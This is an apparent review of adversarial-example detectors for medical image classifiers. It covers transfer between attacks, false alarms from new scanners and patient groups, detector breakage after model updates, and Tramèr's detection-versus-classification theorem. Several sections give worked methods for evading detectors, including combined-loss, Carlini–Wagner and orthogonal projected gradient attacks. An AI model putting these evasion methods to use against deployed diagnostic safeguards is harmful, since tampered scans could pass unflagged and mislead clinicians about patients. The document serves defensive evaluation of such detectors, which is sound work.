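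All four attacks limited the largest change to any pixel and followed the gradients of the same classifier. BIM and PGD differ mainly in their starting point, and this study's version of the Carlini–Wagner attack takes the same projected steps as PGD but uses a different loss. In Metzen's table, detectors also transferred well between FGSM and the iterative L∞ attack, at 84% and 88%, but scored poorly when the perturbation was measured differently. Ma and colleagues did not vary this measure, and they did not test attacks that change a few pixels by a lot or attacks confined to the diseased area.

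It is also somewhat unclear which detector they tested, because the text describes the support vector machine on quantised features, while the table's caption names the detector that uses unquantised features.

Good transfer among these four attacks is still quite plausible, because the random forest scored above 98% on new patients against each. The result is very little evidence of how it would perform against other kinds of attack.

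### Comparing each image with a clean one

*Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports better transfer with a different design. For each incoming image, the system picks a random training image with the same predicted label. It joins the classifier's last features for both images into one list and passes it to a small network with two hidden layers, which decides whether the two images belong together.

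The reasoning is that a parrot image altered so that the classifier calls it a zebra still has some parrot features, so it will match a real zebra image less well than another real zebra image would. The team trained the network only on BIM images, with each pixel changed by at most 4 levels. They tested it on 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet photographs for each attack. The table shows accuracy at the same 4-level limit.

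| Classifier | BIM | MI-FGSM | SINI-FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Inception V3 | 96.6% | 98.3% | 93.6% | 89.4% |
| EfficientNet B0 | 97.3% | 97.8% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 98.9% | 99.2% | 97.4% | 98.4% |

MI-FGSM and SINI-FGSM are iterative versions of FGSM designed to transfer between classifiers. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including some that don't need the classifier's weights. The lowest score was 89.4%, on AutoAttack images. If the false positive rate was the same in all the Inception tests, it was at most 2.5%, and the detector caught only 79–81% of those images.

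These are good results for a detector trained on one attack, but they cover the easier kind of transfer, to budgets at least as large as the one used in training. The test used budgets of 4, 8 and 16, while BIM defeated medical classifiers at 1/255. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be weaker against small perturbations.

Feature squeezing simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it, and flags the image if the classifier's prediction changes much. In one comparison, its accuracy on SINI-FGSM images fell from 70% at a perturbation budget of 4 to 49% at 16, although larger perturbations are usually easier to detect. A large perturbation presumably survives the smoothing, so the wrong prediction changes too little for the detector to flag the image. A developer who uses a detector of this type should test large budgets as well as small ones.

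Mu's design has two further problems in medical use. A clean scan that the classifier misdiagnoses will also match its predicted class poorly, so the detector may flag it as an attack. And because the comparison image is chosen at random, the same scan could pass one time and be flagged the next. Averaging over ten or twenty comparison images would make the result more consistent.

### How missed attacks show in the logs

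When a detector fails to recognise an attack, its own records show almost no sign of the failure. The hypothetical hospital with 10 tampered scans a year and a false positive rate of 0.1% expects about 100 false flags a year, and chance alone moves that number up or down by about 10. If the detector went from catching nearly all the tampered scans to catching none, the total number of flags would also fall by about 10, which would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

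Evidence that a detector is missing attacks has to come from outside the detector. Radiologists may start to disagree with the classifier more often, particularly on scans where it was very confident. Automatically comparing a random sample of unflagged scans with the originals on the scanner can reveal tampering that the detector wasn't trained to recognize, but if only 10 scans in 100,000 have been altered, a small sample will rarely include one.

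To reduce these misses, the developer can train the detector on attacks that use different measures of perturbation size. Testing it on a family of attacks left out of training also helps, because that score better indicates how the detector will do on the next unfamiliar attack than its score on the training mixture does.

### Harmless changes that look like attacks

A detector learns what clean scans look like from those in its training data. Scanners differ in noise, sharpness and image processing, so a pixel-based detector that has learned to treat faint, fine-grained variation as a sign of attack may flag clean scans from a noisier machine. JPEG compression may also cause false alarms, because it rounds off fine detail in small blocks and can leave faint edges between them. Detectors that look for unusual features have a more basic problem because they respond to anything far from the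 training images, whether the cause is an attack, a metal implant or a rare disease.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue that a classifier's mistakes on randomly corrupted images and on adversarial ones are the same phenomenon. If so, a detector that relies on signs of a classifier failing will often react to both.

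The measurements below come from photographs and handwritten digits, so they are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a hospital. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector that needs no adversarial images for training. It tries to reconstruct the outputs of the classifier's earlier layers from the output of its last layer, and flags an image when the reconstruction is poor for a few layers. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, the false-positive rate stayed near 5% under faint random noise but rose to 17.5% at a noise level of 32/255.

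Another detector, *USAD* (2026), examines images in batches. On CIFAR-10.1, a second collection of clean photographs made to resemble CIFAR-10, one of its two tests wrongly flagged 7.77% of batches. The same test caught every batch of images attacked with PGD at 4/255.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.43% accuracy under Gaussian noise and cites this as evidence that its detector doesn't mistake natural corruption for an attack. If half the test images were attacked, the reported precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 3%. That is low compared with the other results, but it would still mean about 3,000 false flags per 100,000 clean scans.

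Mu and colleagues also tested a detector borrowed from steganalysis that compares neighbouring pixels. Adding Gaussian noise to the images before the attack reduced its accuracy from 98% to 50%, the same as flagging every image or none. The noise had a standard deviation of about 5/255, slightly more than the attack's size of 4/255. Changing the resizing method moved the detector's accuracy by 2 to 4 points, so a software update that changes how scans are shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels could also affect it. The accuracy of Mu and colleagues' own detector changed by less than one point in all of these tests.

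A flag on a noisy scan that nobody has tampered with can still be useful, because the model's diagnosis may be unreliable. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) counts it as a success that its detectors almost always flag corrupted digits, because people can still read those digits and classifiers often can't. In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020), adversarial scores for corrupted photographs were 2.91 to 5.87 times higher when the corruption had turned a correct prediction into a wrong one than when it hadn't affected the prediction.

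### What a new scanner does to the false alarm rate

A small shift in scores can multiply false alarms, most of all at the strict thresholds that hospitals need. If the scores of clean scans follow a normal distribution and a new scanner raises them all by one standard deviation, the false alarm rate grows by a larger factor at a stricter threshold.

| False positive rate before | After the shift | Increase |
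|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 5 times |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 18 times |
| 0.0095% | 0.32% | 33 times |

Real scores won't exactly follow a normal distribution, especially in the extreme tail, but the pattern holds for many distributions. A test at 5%, the level Yun and colleagues used under noise, may therefore understate the relative increase at a stricter threshold.

The shift shows up in the median score long before it shows up in the flags. After the change, about 42 of every 50 clean scans score above the old median, up from about 25, which is hard to mistake for chance. Those same 50 scans would raise only about one flag at a threshold that used to give 0.1% false positives. Plotting each scanner's median every day would therefore reveal the problem within a day or two. It also helps to tell a new scanner from an attack, because tampering with a few scans barely moves the median.

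The usual remedy is to recalibrate. Yun and colleagues set their threshold from ranked scores on clean images, which assumes that the calibration images and future ones are exchangeable, roughly meaning that nothing distinguishes one group from the other. A new scanner violates that assumption. *USAD* suggests choosing the threshold so that only 1%, 3% or 5% of the shifted clean batches are flagged. This should miss few additional attacks in *USAD*'s setting, because its test separated shifted batches from attacked ones with an AUC of 99.96%. A higher threshold would miss more attacks if they were fainter.

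Recalibrating at a strict threshold takes many scans. Showing that the false-alarm rate on a new machine is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean scans with no false alarm, which is a month of output at 100 scans a day. In the meantime, the developer could subtract each scanner's median score and divide by the spread of its scores. This needs only a few hundred scans, but it corrects the tail only if the shape of the distribution hasn't changed. The calibration scans should come straight from the scanner so that tampered files aren't counted as normal.

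Training can also make the detector less sensitive to harmless changes. The developer can add noisy, compressed and differently resized scans to the training set and label them clean. Scans with an adversarial perturbation whose pixels are randomly shuffled would be a particularly useful addition. Bortsova and colleagues found that shuffled perturbations hardly affect a classifier. Because they are exactly as large as real ones, the detector can't separate the two by size alone.

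### Patient groups

A detector can have an acceptable overall false positive rate but a poor one for some patients. Suppose 5% of a hospital's scans are of children, and the developer trained the detector almost entirely on scans of adults. If the false positive rate is 1% for children and 0.053% for adults, the overall rate is about 0.1%. In 100,000 scans, the detector would wrongly flag about 100, and about half of those would be among the 5,000 scans of children. The system would withhold the AI result about 19 times as often for children as for adults, and children would wait longer for a reading where the AI works alone.

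The detector could also raise more false alarms for patients who have implants or unusual anatomy, or for patients with darker skin if most of the training images show moles on pale skin. The log shows this only if staff can break flags down by group. Each group also needs enough patients, because 3,000 clean scans from adults don't measure the false alarm rate for children. The best fix is to add scans from the under-represented group to the training set. A separate threshold for each group would equalise the false alarm rates, but the detector would then be more likely to miss attacks on the group with the higher threshold.

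### When the classifier changes

A detector that reads a classifier's inner layers depends on what each feature means in that particular network. If someone reordered the 128 deep features of a chest X-ray classifier and reordered the last layer's weights to match, every diagnosis would stay the same. But a random forest that checks whether feature 37 exceeds 0.8 would now be checking a different feature, and its output would be meaningless. Retraining changes much more than the order. A light update that starts from the old weights probably disturbs the features less than training from scratch, but a developer should measure this.

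In monitoring data, this failure appears as a sudden change in scores on every scanner on the day of the update. Flags may go down, which staff could mistake for an improvement. The product should therefore block a detector from running with a classifier version it wasn't trained for. A retrained detector also needs a new threshold. A detector that takes only pixels will run as before, but it needs retesting because attacks on the new classifier may leave a different pattern.

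### Moving a detector to a new network

In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to keep part of the old detector. Their system takes features from four depths of the classifier and converts the features at each depth into a node, a list of 128 numbers. It measures how similar the nodes are, lets similar nodes exchange information over two rounds, and uses the result to decide whether the image is adversarial. They hope the relations between depths carry over to a new classifier even if the individual features don't.

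When the classifier changes, the part that compares nodes stays frozen. The developer trains only new conversion layers and a small correction for each node:

$$\tilde v = v_{new} + 0.1\,\tanh\big(R(v_{new}, v_{old})\big).$$

Here $v_{new}$ and $v_{old}$ are the nodes that the new and old classifiers produce for the same image, and $R$ is a small network. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so the correction can move each number by at most 0.1.

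Vashagh and Razavi-Far moved detectors between ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and MobileNetV2 on three datasets of 32 × 32 pixel images. Every test attack tried to fool both the detector and the classifier. Across all experiments, the average AUC was 29.9% for the old detector reused directly, 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch and 87.7% for GraphRectify. GraphRectify's advantage depended on how much training data the new detector had.

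| Share of training data | From scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.9% | 76.4% |
| 5% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| 10% | 85.6% | 90.3% |
| 25% | 85.4% | 91.8% |
| 100% | 85.0% | 91.8% |

The 29.9% for direct reuse overstates the damage an ordinary model update would do. Where layer sizes didn't match, the conversion layers kept their random initial weights, and the transfer to MobileNetV2 gave an AUC of 14.1%. The two transfers between ResNets, whose standard versions have matching layer sizes, gave 44.4% and 31.1%. The attacks also pushed each image towards a "clean" verdict, which may partly explain the scores below chance. None of the tests covered the most common kind of update, in which the architecture stays the same and only the weights change.

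The comparison with training from scratch probably overstates GraphRectify's advantage. On CIFAR-10, each new detector trained for five epochs of at most 2,560 images, or 12,800 in total, even when 42,000 were available. This limit would explain why the from-scratch scores stop improving beyond 5% of the data. GraphRectify had the same limit but started from an already trained detector. A longer run from scratch might close much of the gap, and it is the obvious first thing to try for a medical developer with plenty of scans.

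GraphRectify also requires keeping the old classifier installed, because the correction needs $v_{old}$ for every new image. Both classifiers have to process each scan, which roughly doubles the computation if they are similar in size.

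## How an attacker who knows the detector evades it

The detector is itself a neural network, so an attacker who knows it can calculate how each pixel affects its score in the same way they calculate the pixel's effect on the diagnosis. The attacker can then run a single search for an image that gets both a wrong diagnosis and a low detector score.

A second network may add little protection, as the earlier linear model of a chest X-ray shows. Changing all 50,176 pixels by 1/255 raised that model's pneumothorax score by 1.97, from −1.0 to +0.97. Suppose a linear detector has weights of the same size, and a change that raises the pneumothorax score also raises the alarm score at three-quarters of the pixels and lowers it at the rest. An attacker who ignores the detector raises the alarm score by 0.98.

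An attacker who knows the detector's weights first makes the same change to the other quarter of the pixels, which raises the pneumothorax score by 0.49 in total and lowers the alarm score by 0.49. Changing 15,000 of the remaining pixels then raises both scores by 0.59. The pneumothorax score ends at +0.08, a probability of 52%, and the alarm score has risen by only 0.10.

### Adding the detector to the attacker's objective

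Metzen and colleagues described this weakness in the same paper that introduced their detector. Their attacker looks for the image that maximises

$$(1-\sigma)\,\ell_{cls}(x,y) + \sigma\,\ell_{det}(x,1).$$

The first term is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$. The second is the detector's loss for the label 1, "adversarial", which equals $-\ln p_{adv}$ and grows as the detector's output $p_{adv}$ falls. The weight $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The attack is an ordinary attack on the classifier at $\sigma = 0$, while at $\sigma = 1$ it only tries to evade the detector, which the attacker can do by leaving the image unchanged.

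The search takes repeated small steps, as the basic iterative method does, but combines the signs of two gradients:

$$x^{t} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{t-1} + \alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell_{cls}) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell_{det})\big]\Big).$$

Metzen and colleagues found that the attack needed a small step size and used $\alpha = 0.25$ grey levels, with a perturbation budget of one level. At $\sigma = 0.3$, a pixel's value changes by 0.25 levels if the classifier's and detector's gradients point the same way. If they conflict, it changes by $0.25 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.1$ levels in the direction that fools the classifier. For any $\sigma$ below 0.5, the detector's gradient can shrink a pixel's change but can't reverse it, so the search is fairly crude.

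The attack defeated the detector. On CIFAR-10, at $\sigma = 0.3$ and $0.4$, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. The researchers scored the detector only on attacks that had changed the classifier's answer, so images that the attacker had barely changed didn't count as evasions.

An attacker who targets both the classifier and the detector needs more access than one who targets the classifier alone, because users often see a classifier's predictions while the detector's output stays inside the system. Hiding that output gives weak protection in a hospital, because anyone who sees that the product has withheld a result can guess that the detector flagged the image, and an attacker who takes the product apart may find both networks.

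### Retraining the detector against the attack

Metzen and colleagues then trained a detector on attacks of this kind. The attack depends on the detector's weights, which change throughout training, so they couldn't prepare the adversarial copies in advance. They computed new attacks for every small batch of images, altered each image with a probability of one half, and drew $\sigma$ at random between 0 and 1. They report that training stabilized without careful tuning, although the detector and the attack kept adapting to each other, which could have made training cycle indefinitely.

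The retrained detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every $\sigma$ tested. On an equal mix of clean and attacked images, 70% accuracy means that the detection rate is 40 percentage points higher than the false positive rate. If the detector flags no clean images, it catches 40% of the attacks. If it makes both kinds of error equally often, it catches 70% of the attacks but also flags 30% of clean images, or about 30,000 scans a year in the hypothetical hospital that processes 100,000.

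A hospital would need a much stricter threshold, and the paper gives no detection rate for one. We can estimate it roughly by assuming that the scores of clean and attacked images follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that the detector missed 30% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 30% of clean ones. Raising the threshold until only 0.1% of clean images trigger an alarm would then cut the detection rate from 70% to about 2%. A hospital with 10 tampered scans a year would catch about one every five years.

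Even the 70% accuracy may slightly overstate how well the detector works, because dropping the failed attacks could have left more clean images than attacked ones in the test. With 70 attacked images for every 100 clean ones, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 59% of the time.

Metzen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the retrained detector is harder to fool. There may be fewer images that fool both networks, or those images may be scattered so irregularly that they are hard to find with a gradient-based search. In the second case, a better search might still succeed.

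### Treating the two networks as one

Carlini and Wagner used a better search. They combined the classifier and the detector into a single model with one extra class, "adversarial", and ran their own attack on it. If the classifier has $N$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$, and $D$ is the detector's logit, the combined model's logits are

$$G_i = z_i \ \text{ for } i \le N, \qquad G_{N+1} = (1 + D)\cdot \max_j z_j .$$

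$D$ is positive when the detector's output is above 0.5. As long as the highest classifier logit is positive, the extra class therefore scores highest exactly when the detector would flag the image.

Suppose an altered X-ray shows a patient with pneumothorax, but the classifier gives pneumothorax a logit of 3 and "normal" a logit of 5, so it wrongly favors "normal". With a detector logit of 0.4, the extra class gets $(1 + 0.4) \times 5 = 7$, the highest of the three, so the system flags the image. If the attacker changes the pixels to lower the detector logit to −0.2 without changing the other two logits, the extra class gets $(1 - 0.2) \times 5 = 4$. "Normal" is now highest at 5, so the system accepts the image.

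The attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for not yet reaching the target class $t$:

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} G_i(x') - G_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The margin $\kappa$ controls how confidently the combined model should choose the target. In the example, the highest rival score minus the score for "normal" is $7-5 = 2$ before the change and $4-5 = -1$ after it. With $\kappa = 0$, the penalty reaches zero as soon as "normal" ties with the highest rival, and the search can then focus on shrinking the perturbation.

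Carlini and Wagner multiply the extra class's score by the highest logit to keep it on roughly the same scale as the other classes' scores. The constant $c$ has to balance the penalty against the size of the perturbation, and no single value works if the penalty varies by several orders of magnitude during the search.

The construction fails if every classifier logit is negative. For example, if the classifier's logits are −3 and −2 and the detector's logit is 0.4, the extra class gets a logit of −2.8. That is below −2, so an image that the real detector flags would seem to have passed. Anyone reusing the method can avoid this by adding the same constant to all the classifier's logits, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.

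### What evasion cost the attacker

The attack succeeded on every handwritten-digit image against Gong's separate detector network. Grosse's design already has an extra class, so Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, again with 100% success. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbation needed with and without each defence. Each attack aimed for one particular wrong class.

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
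|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues, extra class | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Gong and colleagues, separate network | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Metzen and colleagues, inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Random switching-off of units | Digits | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Random switching-off of units | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Grosse's and Gong's detectors forced the attacker to change the digits by only 10–13% more, and the CIFAR-10 images by less than 5% more. Metzen's detector increased the required change by 34%, but only to a length of 0.227, where pixel values span a range of 1. Spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image, a perturbation of that length changes each value by about one level out of 255. The altered images still looked identical to the originals. Carlini and Wagner tested the ordinary version of Metzen's detector, not the retrained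 one.

Evading the kernel density detector, which scored close to 100% on medical scans when the attacker ignored it, required a different penalty. Carlini and Wagner first fooled the classifier in the usual way, then ran a second search from that image that also penalised low density, until the image looked more typical of its new class than half of the training images. On digits, this nearly doubled the perturbation, enough that people could begin to notice it. On CIFAR-10, kernel density had already failed against attacks that ignored it.

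An attack can fail because of its choice of penalty, even when the detector is not strong. One detector randomly switches off some of the classifier's units and measures how much the predictions vary. When Carlini and Wagner put this variance score into their combined model, the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the attack's failure to the score, which uses probabilities instead of logits and so changes too unevenly for any constant $c$ to work.

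Carlini and Wagner evaded the variance detector by fixing the network's random choices in several different ways, which gave several ordinary networks, and searching for an image that all of them assigned to the same wrong class. The attack didn't use the variance score, but predictions that agree have little variance, so the detector had little to flag. The attack succeeded 98% of the time. This was still the hardest detector to evade on CIFAR-10, where evading it made the perturbation about five times longer, though people couldn't see the change. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they tested that they had not completely broken.

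They conclude that detectors made from a second neural network, or from extra layers, were the least effective of the designs they tested. They argue that an attacker who can fool one network can plausibly fool two.

### When the attacker can't see the detector's weights

Keeping the detector's weights secret helps less than a developer might hope. To simulate a transfer attack, Carlini and Wagner split the training images in half, trained one copy of a detector on each half, computed attacks on the first copy and tried them on the second.

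For Metzen's detector, they assumed that the attacker still had the classifier's weights. Attacks that only just fooled the first detector got past the second 84% of the time. Raising the margin $\kappa$, so that the attack beat the first detector comfortably, increased this to 98% and made the perturbation 28% longer. (The paper says these results come from handwritten digits, but it describes testing this detector on CIFAR-10, so that is probably a slip.)

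Grosse's design combines the classifier and detector in one network, and the attacker had no access to its weights. Transfer attacks succeeded 98% of the time with an average perturbation of 5.3. They had the same success rate against an unprotected classifier with an average perturbation of 5.1. Hiding the weights raised the required perturbation to about two and a half times the 2.05 needed with full access, but the detector added only 4% to that.

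Kernel density detectors were even easier to evade. An attacker who had only 5% of the training images, none of which the defender had used, built a substitute detector from them and evaded the real one with no increase in distortion. Any clean images of the right class seem to show well enough where the dense regions are. By the same logic, a hospital should not count on keeping its training scans private to protect a kernel density detector, because an attacker could use scans from a public collection.

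### When the two gradients conflict

An attack can fail because the detector is good or because the attacker's search for an adversarial image is poor, and the results look the same in a table. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* why searches are often poor when they use a fixed weight to add two losses, one for fooling the classifier and one for evading the detector.

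An attacker who knows the detector can search for a perturbation that fools both the classifier and the detector by optimizing a weighted sum of two objectives, one for each network. The search may use too much of the allowed perturbation to push the detector's score far below the threshold, where further reductions gain nothing, while the classifier still gives the correct answer. This is called perturbation waste. Tuning the weight helps, but the right weight differs from image to image and may change during the search.

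The classifier's and detector's gradients can also partly oppose each other. In an image with only two pixels, for example, the direction that best fools the classifier might be the unit vector $u = (1, 0)$, and the direction that best lowers the alarm might be the unit vector $v = (-0.8, 0.6)$. Each unit step along $u$ gains 1 against the classifier but loses 0.8 against the detector, so a search that alternates between the two directions keeps undoing much of its own progress. Adding the gradients together can be worse. If the detector's gradient is ten times as long as the classifier's, the sum is $(1,0) + (-8, 6) = (-7, 6)$, which moves the image 7 units back towards the correct diagnosis. A researcher who used this sum might mistakenly report that the detector had stopped the attack.

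Bryniarski and colleagues propose two remedies. The selective attack works on one network at a time. It follows the classifier's gradient until the diagnosis is wrong and then the detector's, switching back if the diagnosis becomes correct again. The orthogonal attack does the same but first removes the part of each step that would affect the other network:

$$u' = u - \frac{u\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v = (1,0) + 0.8\,(-0.8,\,0.6) = (0.36,\ 0.48).$$

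This step gains 0.36 against the classifier and, to a first approximation, loses nothing against the detector. A real image has tens of thousands of pixels, so many directions help against one network without hurting against the other. The step shrinks to zero only if the two gradients point in the same or opposite directions.

The paper's formula has the projection the wrong way round, although the text describes it correctly. In the example, the printed formula gives $(1.8, 0)$, a longer step in the direction that most sets back the attack on the detector. Developers implementing the attack should check that the dot product of each step with the other network's gradient is close to zero.

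They tried both attacks on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. The first plants hidden patterns in the classifier to steer attacks towards changes that are easy to recognise. The second trains another network on the classifier's inner activations, as Metzen's does. The third compares the classifier's output with that of a twin classifier given a transformed copy of the image, and the fourth uses statistics of neighbouring pixels borrowed from steganalysis. The table gives the joint evasion rate, which is the share of attacks that both reached a randomly chosen wrong class and went unflagged, with the threshold set for 5% false positives.

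| Detector | Originally reported | Better new attack, budget 0.01 | Better new attack, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden patterns | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Inner activations | at most 13% | 83% | 100% |
| Transformed twin | at most 9% | 93% | 100% |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, and one of 0.031 is about 8/255. A hospital would set a stricter threshold than 5%, which could only help the attacker, because every image that passes at 5% also passes at a higher threshold.

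Neither attack was always better. Against the inner-activation detector at the smaller budget, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time and the orthogonal attack 37%. If Bryniarski and colleagues had run only the orthogonal attack, this detector would have looked much stronger than it was. They warn other researchers against applying their method without adapting it to the defence.

The detector based on neighbouring pixels rounds its measurements, so it has no useful gradient. Attackers wrote a smooth approximation of the counting step and followed the gradient of that approximation. They also replaced the set of simple classifiers at the end of the detector with a small neural network, so the result is stronger evidence about the pixel statistics than about the original detector. It still suggests that a developer can't rely on a non-differentiable step to stop attackers.

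### What a truly robust detector would imply

A detector that resists these attacks may still be possible, but Tramèr (2021) proved a result in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that makes most claims to have built one hard to believe.

He treats the classifier and detector as one system that either returns a label or rejects the image. The system is robust on a scan at distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts the original with the right diagnosis and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either rejects it or still gives the right diagnosis. From any such system, he constructs a classifier that never rejects and gives the right diagnosis for every altered version within $\epsilon/2$:

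1. Run the system on the incoming image. If it accepts the image, return its diagnosis.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within $\epsilon/2$ of that image for any version that the system accepts.
3. Return the diagnosis for that version. If there is none, return a random one.

A one-pixel example shows why this works. Let $\epsilon$ be 4 grey levels and let the pixel's original value be 100. The attacker may change it by 2 levels, say to 102. If the system rejects the result, the new classifier tries the values from 100 to 104. That range includes the original value, which the system accepts, so the search will find at least one accepted version. Any version it finds is at most 2 levels from the altered image and therefore at most 4 from the original. The system is robust up to 4 levels, so its diagnosis for that version is correct.

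If the system accepts the altered image in step 1, that image is also within 4 levels, and its diagnosis is correct for the same reason. The argument works for whole images and for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. It resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any image that has a neighbour within $\epsilon/2$ with a different diagnosis. Detection is therefore easier than classification in the limited sense that it can cover perturbations twice as large.

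Nobody could run the new classifier as described. If each pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale X-ray can go up or down one level or stay the same, there are $3^{50{,}176}$ versions to check, a number with almost 24,000 digits. A search guided by gradients might find an accepted version quickly, but this isn't guaranteed with neural networks.

The theorem shows that a claim about a detector implies an equally strong claim about a classifier, one that needs no extra training images but takes a vast amount of computation to run. It does not prove that robust detectors are impossible, or that any particular detector fails. It also shows nothing new about whether robust classifiers can exist, since most researchers already assume that human vision is one.

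It is not known whether computation alone can provide that robustness. Tramèr knows of no way to do it and cites evidence that the obstacle is a lack of data. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarial training can make a network classify every attacked training image correctly, but the network does much worse on new images that have been attacked. If he is right, a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier deserves as much suspicion as the classifier itself.

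### Checking published claims against the theorem

To apply the theorem, Tramèr adds the classifier's error rate on clean images, the detector's false positive rate and the share of attacks the detector misses. The total is an upper limit on the system's robust error if the attacks tested were the worst possible. For 12 of the 14 published detectors he examined, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known at the time.

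One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% against perturbations of Euclidean length 2.9. The theorem implies that a classifier with 75% robust accuracy exists at half that length, 1.45, but the best actual classifier reached 30% there. A detector for handwritten digits had good reported results with a perturbation budget larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can turn one digit into another, so the test attack must have missed an easy solution. Most of the 14 papers included only attacks that weren't designed to evade the detector.

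Defences with a mathematical guarantee are a useful check on this reasoning because their claims can't be exaggerated. One such classifier has a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 4/255. One such detector has nearly the same guaranteed accuracy, 37%, against perturbations twice as large, up to 8/255.

A medical developer can do the same calculation. Suppose a chest X-ray classifier is wrong on 6% of clean scans, and its detector reportedly catches 99% of all possible attacks up to 1/255 with 1% false positives. The classifier's errors, the missed attacks and the false positives add up to 8%, so the claim implies that a classifier can be at least 92% accurate against attacks up to 0.5/255. The undefended chest X-ray classifier that Ma and colleagues tested fell to 0.6% accuracy at only 0.3/255. A fairer comparison is with the best adversarially trained classifier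 for the same scans. If its accuracy is far below 92%, the most likely explanation is that the attack used to test the detector was too weak.

The theorem doesn't cover attacks that can change one patch of an image by any amount, because patch size is not a distance in the sense the theorem requires. It also can't be applied to results reported only as an AUC, since an AUC doesn't give the two error rates at any one threshold.

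### Retraining with stronger attacks

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) revisited Metzen's idea of retraining, using Bryniarski's attacks. Their detectors were full-size VGG and ResNet networks that take the image as input. Before retraining, all the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD on three collections of photographs, but most had an AUC of 0.00 against the selective and orthogonal attacks with perturbations of up to 16/255.

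An AUC of zero, unlike one of 50%, means that every attacked image had a lower alarm score than every clean one, so the search had lowered the scores much further than evasion required. A developer could catch such images by also flagging unusually low scores, but the attacker could respond by stopping at a score typical of clean images, much as Carlini and Wagner did with kernel density.

The team then retrained the detectors on orthogonal attacks without changing the classifiers. Average AUCs rose to 0.98 or 0.99. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, the attack success rate was at most 6% for every detector and zero for most. If this result held up, it would be far better than Metzen's 70%.

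There are good reasons to doubt this result. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers is wrong on 5.8% of clean images, and its detector wrongly flags 5% of them. Since no attacks got through, the system would have a robust accuracy of at least 89% against perturbations of up to 16/255. By Tramèr's theorem, that implies a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best classifier in his comparison reached only 79% at 4/255, a much easier test, and 59% at 10/255.

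Lapid and colleagues also report that the attack generally succeeded less often as its budget grew, and that up to 17% of attacks got through at some smaller budgets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can use any perturbation that fits within a smaller budget, so a well-run attack should never do worse with a larger one. They also found that the attack's loss stopped improving after a few steps, at a level far higher than before retraining, and took this as a sign of robustness. It could equally mean that the gradients no longer gave the attack a useful direction, the less reassuring of the two explanations Metzen and colleagues gave for their own result.

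### A detector-aware test from 2026

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, October 2026) describes one of the newest detectors, and its result is more modest and more believable. The detector uses a CLIP-style model, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to compare each image with 70 general descriptions in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. From the scores it computes 43 numbers, including how evenly the matches spread over the categories, whether related descriptions get similar scores, and how much a slight shift or blur of the image changes the scores. A small network turns these numbers into an alarm score.

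The table compares AUCs for attacks designed without the detector in mind and attacks designed to account for it. The flow attack bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly. The two sets of results come from separate experiments that may have differed in other ways, so the size of each drop is approximate.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, detector ignored | CIFAR-10, detector known | STL-10, detector ignored | STL-10, detector known |
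|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 98.9% | 82.4% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| Flow | 99.9% | 76.9% | 99.5% | 84.1% |

Four simpler detectors, including kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality, had average AUCs of 65–75% in the same detector-aware test, so the new design seems to help. The paper describes the new detector's remaining performance as "substantial discriminative ability", which is fair for AUCs of around 80% but would not be enough for a hospital.

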